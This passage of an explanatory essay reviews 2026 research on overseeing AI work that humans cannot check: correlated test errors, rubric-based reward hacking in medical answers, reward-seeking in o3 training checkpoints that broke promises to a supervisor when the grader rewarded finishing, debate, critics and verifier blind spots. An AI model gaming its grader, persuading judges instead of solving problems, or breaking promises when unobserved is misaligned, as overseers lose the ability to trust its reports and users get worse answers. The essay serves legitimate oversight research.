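| All five miss it | 0.03% | 10% |
| A system that passes all five is flawed | 0.004% | 1.1% |

Each test looks the same in both columns when examined separately, but the risk after five passes is about 300 times higher in the second column. A sixth test that shares the flaw would leave the joint miss rate at about 10%, while one that has the same 20% miss rate but does not share the flaw would cut it to 2%.

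Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the same theory of how models acquire their personalities. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail. Errors can also be correlated because agents share training data, reviewers share biases or experiments share methods.

Research on judge models shows that people can correct for shared errors once they have measured them. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted how accurate a panel of copies of one judge would be. The predictions were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points when they assumed the copies' errors were independent, and by less than 1 point when they used the measured correlation. But measuring the correlation required tasks with known answers, which a safety assessment lacks.

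Checking that tests are independent in pairs does not show that they are independent as a group. Suppose a flaw comes in four equally likely forms. Tests A, B and C all miss the first form, and each also misses a different one of the other three. Each test then misses half the flaws, and any two tests both miss a quarter, as they would if they were independent. But all three together also miss a quarter, twice the one-eighth that independence would give.

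An assessor could avoid much of this by relying on a few decisive experiments. But if an agent picks the experiments, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

### When grades become a training signal

Developers already train models on grades that nobody can fully check. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a request, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Software can score mathematics and code. For open-ended work, many developers now base the reward on a rubric, and a judge model checks which criteria each answer meets. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including answers that score well only because of the judge's mistakes or gaps in the rubric.

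Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Three leading models, which took no part in the training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics.

Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply while the outside panel's score levelled off. The researchers looked at criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three outside models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training under the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong judge. The mistakes were ordinary, such as accepting an answer that met half of a two-part requirement or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim.

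A better judge did not solve the second problem. The outside models compared answers to medical prompts from before and after training with the strong judge. Using the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% penalised faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it might mislead.

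The verdicts without a rubric also came from models, and some recent judges mark long answers down, so the 78.4% may overstate the harm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical rubrics, then tested it against criteria that practising clinicians wrote and the training had not used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised the model's usual HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the clinicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case.

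The paper traces this to adding up points. As in the wasp-sting example, easy points can offset a dangerous mistake, and a model in training can exploit this. A reminder to drink water may earn as many points as a correct decision about urgency and is much easier to write. Length alone did not explain the fall, since answers 42% shorter did no better on the clinicians' criteria. A judge model applied those criteria, so the evidence still depends partly on a model's judgment.

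A rising total score can hide declines in particular aspects of quality. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) split rubrics into these aspects and found that some got worse as the total rose.

Developers can watch for the problem by having a stronger judge grade the same answers throughout training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this and tracks whether the gap between the two judges' scores widens. It does not interpret the size of the gap, because the stronger judge can also be wrong. It argues that a fixed bias in either judge could not make the gap widen. However, a bias that depends on the answers could. If the stronger judge dislikes long answers and training makes answers longer, the gap will widen even if the quality of the answers stays the same.

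### Learning what the grader wants

Beyond learning to pass one rubric, a model may learn the more general skill of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like a well-intentioned model whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI, found a way to separate the two. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described a grader that rewards one thing and a company leadership that wants the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference in behaviour between the copies:

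grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it) − (rate when the grader rewards its opposite)

The documents have to describe a grader whose preferences conflict with somebody else's. If a model learned only that the grader likes a certain style of code, it might adopt that style because it assumed users would like it too.

The researchers applied the method to versions of o3 that OpenAI saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish its task.

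| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests on harmless matters of style, the later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or the company. The gap changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users, leadership and an invented EU law, so the versions had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

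The same team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes checking the method on models whose aims they knew. They trained three copies of an open model, one each to please the user, the grader and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each copy had been trained to please. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had separately trained a copy of the same open model to hack rewards. That copy's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

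These results come from one training run and a limited set of tasks, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The versions had not received the safety training that developers normally apply before release, so the 87% does not describe the released o3. The documents may also have influenced behaviour in unintended ways, since both sets made the early version more honest.

Even so, the 9% is worrying for anyone who relies on tests. A model that keeps its promises because it thinks the grader rewards honesty would do well in a behavioural audit, but the score would not show what it would do with no grader watching. If developers then trained it on its failures, they might only teach it to recognise when honesty is rewarded.

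### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

Researchers have proposed several methods, known together as scalable oversight, for people to supervise work they could not judge unaided. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents in real use.

Decomposition replaces one hard judgement with several easier ones. To decide whether an experiment shows that a model is honest, reviewers might ask whether the code did what the report describes, whether the sample was large enough, and whether the result would hold for a more capable model. A version called recursive reward modelling uses trained models for part of this evaluation but ultimately relies on human judgement. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reduces a disagreement between models to simpler points that a weaker judge can check.

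In the honesty example, reviewers can check the code and the sample size, but whether the result would hold for a more capable model is still a fuzzy question. Bowkis and colleagues argue that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but say that nobody knows how often this is true in safety research. Reviewers also have to combine the answers. If a conclusion depends on 20 independent sub-judgements all being right, and each is right 95% of the time, the conclusion is sound only about 36% of the time. Correlated answers make the calculation much harder, as the five tests show.

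The medical rubrics provide some evidence on recombination, because a rubric also divides quality into parts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped the criteria into a few stages of a consultation. A group earned its points only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. Training on the grouped rubrics instead of the ungrouped ones raised the usual score from 32.1 to 35.0, and the score on the clinicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. The way the parts were combined therefore mattered, but the score on the clinicians' criteria was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers had kept those criteria out of training, but they had no hidden answer for a whole reply.

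### Giving the judge a critic

A critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer and reports them to the judge. The judge then has specific claims to check, which should be easier than searching for faults without help.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a stronger model solved programming tasks and visual puzzles that had hidden correct answers, then argued for its solutions. A weaker judge decided whether each solution was right, with or without hearing a critic's view. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for right and wrong solutions.

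| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was only 7.3 points. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. This is valuable in training because accepting a wrong solution trains the model to produce more like it.

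The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues regard this as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with fewer resources.

The condition is hard to verify when the work has no reference answers, because someone must know which solutions are right to tell whether a critic is better than the judge.

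### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Each has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the judge only has to assess their arguments. In earlier experiments, debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and helped much less when everyone had the same information.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test with people. Participants made 507 judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one of the statements instead, the share did not improve, going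 from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The starting point was low by design, because the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. The final 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Groups did better when they combined their votes weighted by confidence, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

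Models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who needs millions of verdicts for training would have to use model judges, for which the evidence is weaker.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker judge, which stayed the same throughout training, decided whether to accept each solution. If the judge accepted a solution in 6 of 8 readings, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

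| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). More importantly, the critic kept accuracy close to its peak as training continued. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while rewards kept rising, because the solver learned to persuade the judge instead of solving the problem. A developer without correct answers could not see the peak and would not know when to stop training.

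In early trials, critics wrote long attacks that swayed the judge and won almost every time, until the researchers limited each attack to between 50 and 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. The team also tried having the solver set out its work in short numbered steps, a simple form of decomposition, but accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

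### Training on checkable tasks

Another approach is to train a model on tasks that people can check and hope that what it learns transfers to tasks they can't. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then asking it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. The two tasks seem to require the same understanding of how models behave.

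A model could learn to predict the results of a bad honesty test perfectly, but this training would also teach it the test's faults. Checking whether its skill at prediction had transferred to designing experiments would require someone to judge those experiments, which is the task people could not supervise in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on transfer but report none. They also dismiss a common argument for optimism, that models trained largely on mathematics and code have become good at writing. People can judge writing fairly well, so developers may have trained that skill directly.

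The o3 study is indirect evidence that training can transfer something undesirable. The run was meant to improve general abilities, not to teach the model to break promises, yet the later versions' honesty depended more on what they believed the grader would reward. The study did not test whether good judgement transfers from checkable tasks, or whether it transfers more readily than attention to the grader.

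### Why the experiments need hidden answers

Nearly all of these experiments use tasks with known answers, although the methods are meant for tasks without them. When a critic changes a judge's verdict, researchers need the known answer to tell whether the critic has corrected or misled the judge.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, call their version of this approach a wind tunnel, after the chambers used to test model aircraft. A small student model attempts mathematics problems, and a verifier model accepts or rejects each solution without seeing the correct answer. The researchers have the correct answers and use them only to count the verifier's mistakes. The blind spot is the share of the student's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, or 1 minus the verifier's specificity.

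The system gives the user the answers its verifier accepts and sends rejected ones to a more expensive model. With the same verifier, the blind spot grew from 0.12 for a student with 0.5 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) to 0.55 for one with 14 billion, then levelled off. The better student made fewer mistakes, but they were harder for the verifier to detect.

A verifier can miss a larger share of a student's errors and still let fewer reach the user if the student makes fewer errors. Suppose a weak student is wrong on 60% of problems and the verifier accepts 12% of those wrong answers, while a strong student is wrong on 6% and the verifier accepts 55% of those. About 7% of the weak student's answers would be wrong and accepted, compared with 3% of the strong student's. But the verifier would catch 88% of the weak student's errors and only 45% of the strong student's, so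 it would add much less protection as the student improved.

Stronger verifiers reduced the blind spot on harder problems from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.09. One did so partly by being too strict, rejecting 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong.

Rajput and colleagues repeatedly trained a student on corrected versions of the answers that the verifier had rejected. This made the student worse, and the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. But the rate estimated from the verifier's verdicts stayed near 3% throughout, so the system would have looked stable and accurate to an operator without the hidden answers.

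The training result comes from a single run, and all the students were small, older models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But the reason for the gap is general. A verifier's verdicts don't flag the errors it accepts, so no statistic based only on those verdicts will include them.

Wind tunnels can only include tasks that have known answers, and larger models or more runs will not remove that limit. Mathematics problems end in a number, and a critic can point to the line where the reasoning goes wrong. A safety assessment has neither feature, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such work. Blind spots on this work could be larger or smaller than 0.55, and measurements on mathematics cannot determine which. Rajput and colleagues suggest checking a costly panel of models on mathematics and then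 using it as the standard for less clear-cut work. That would assume the panel's accuracy transfers, which the experiment should establish.

To get closer to the real problem, Bowkis and colleagues propose having non-experts supervise work that an expert can judge, then checking their conclusions against the expert's verdict, which they haven't seen. This tests whether a method helps people judge work beyond their own knowledge, although the gap between a novice and an expert may not resemble the gap between an expert and a much more capable AI.

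They can also give agents research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ended, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. These projects require judgement about evidence. But the test can only include questions that researchers consider settled, so its answers will contain any mistake the whole field still shares. In 1880, for example, a physics test built this way would have marked belief in the aether as correct.
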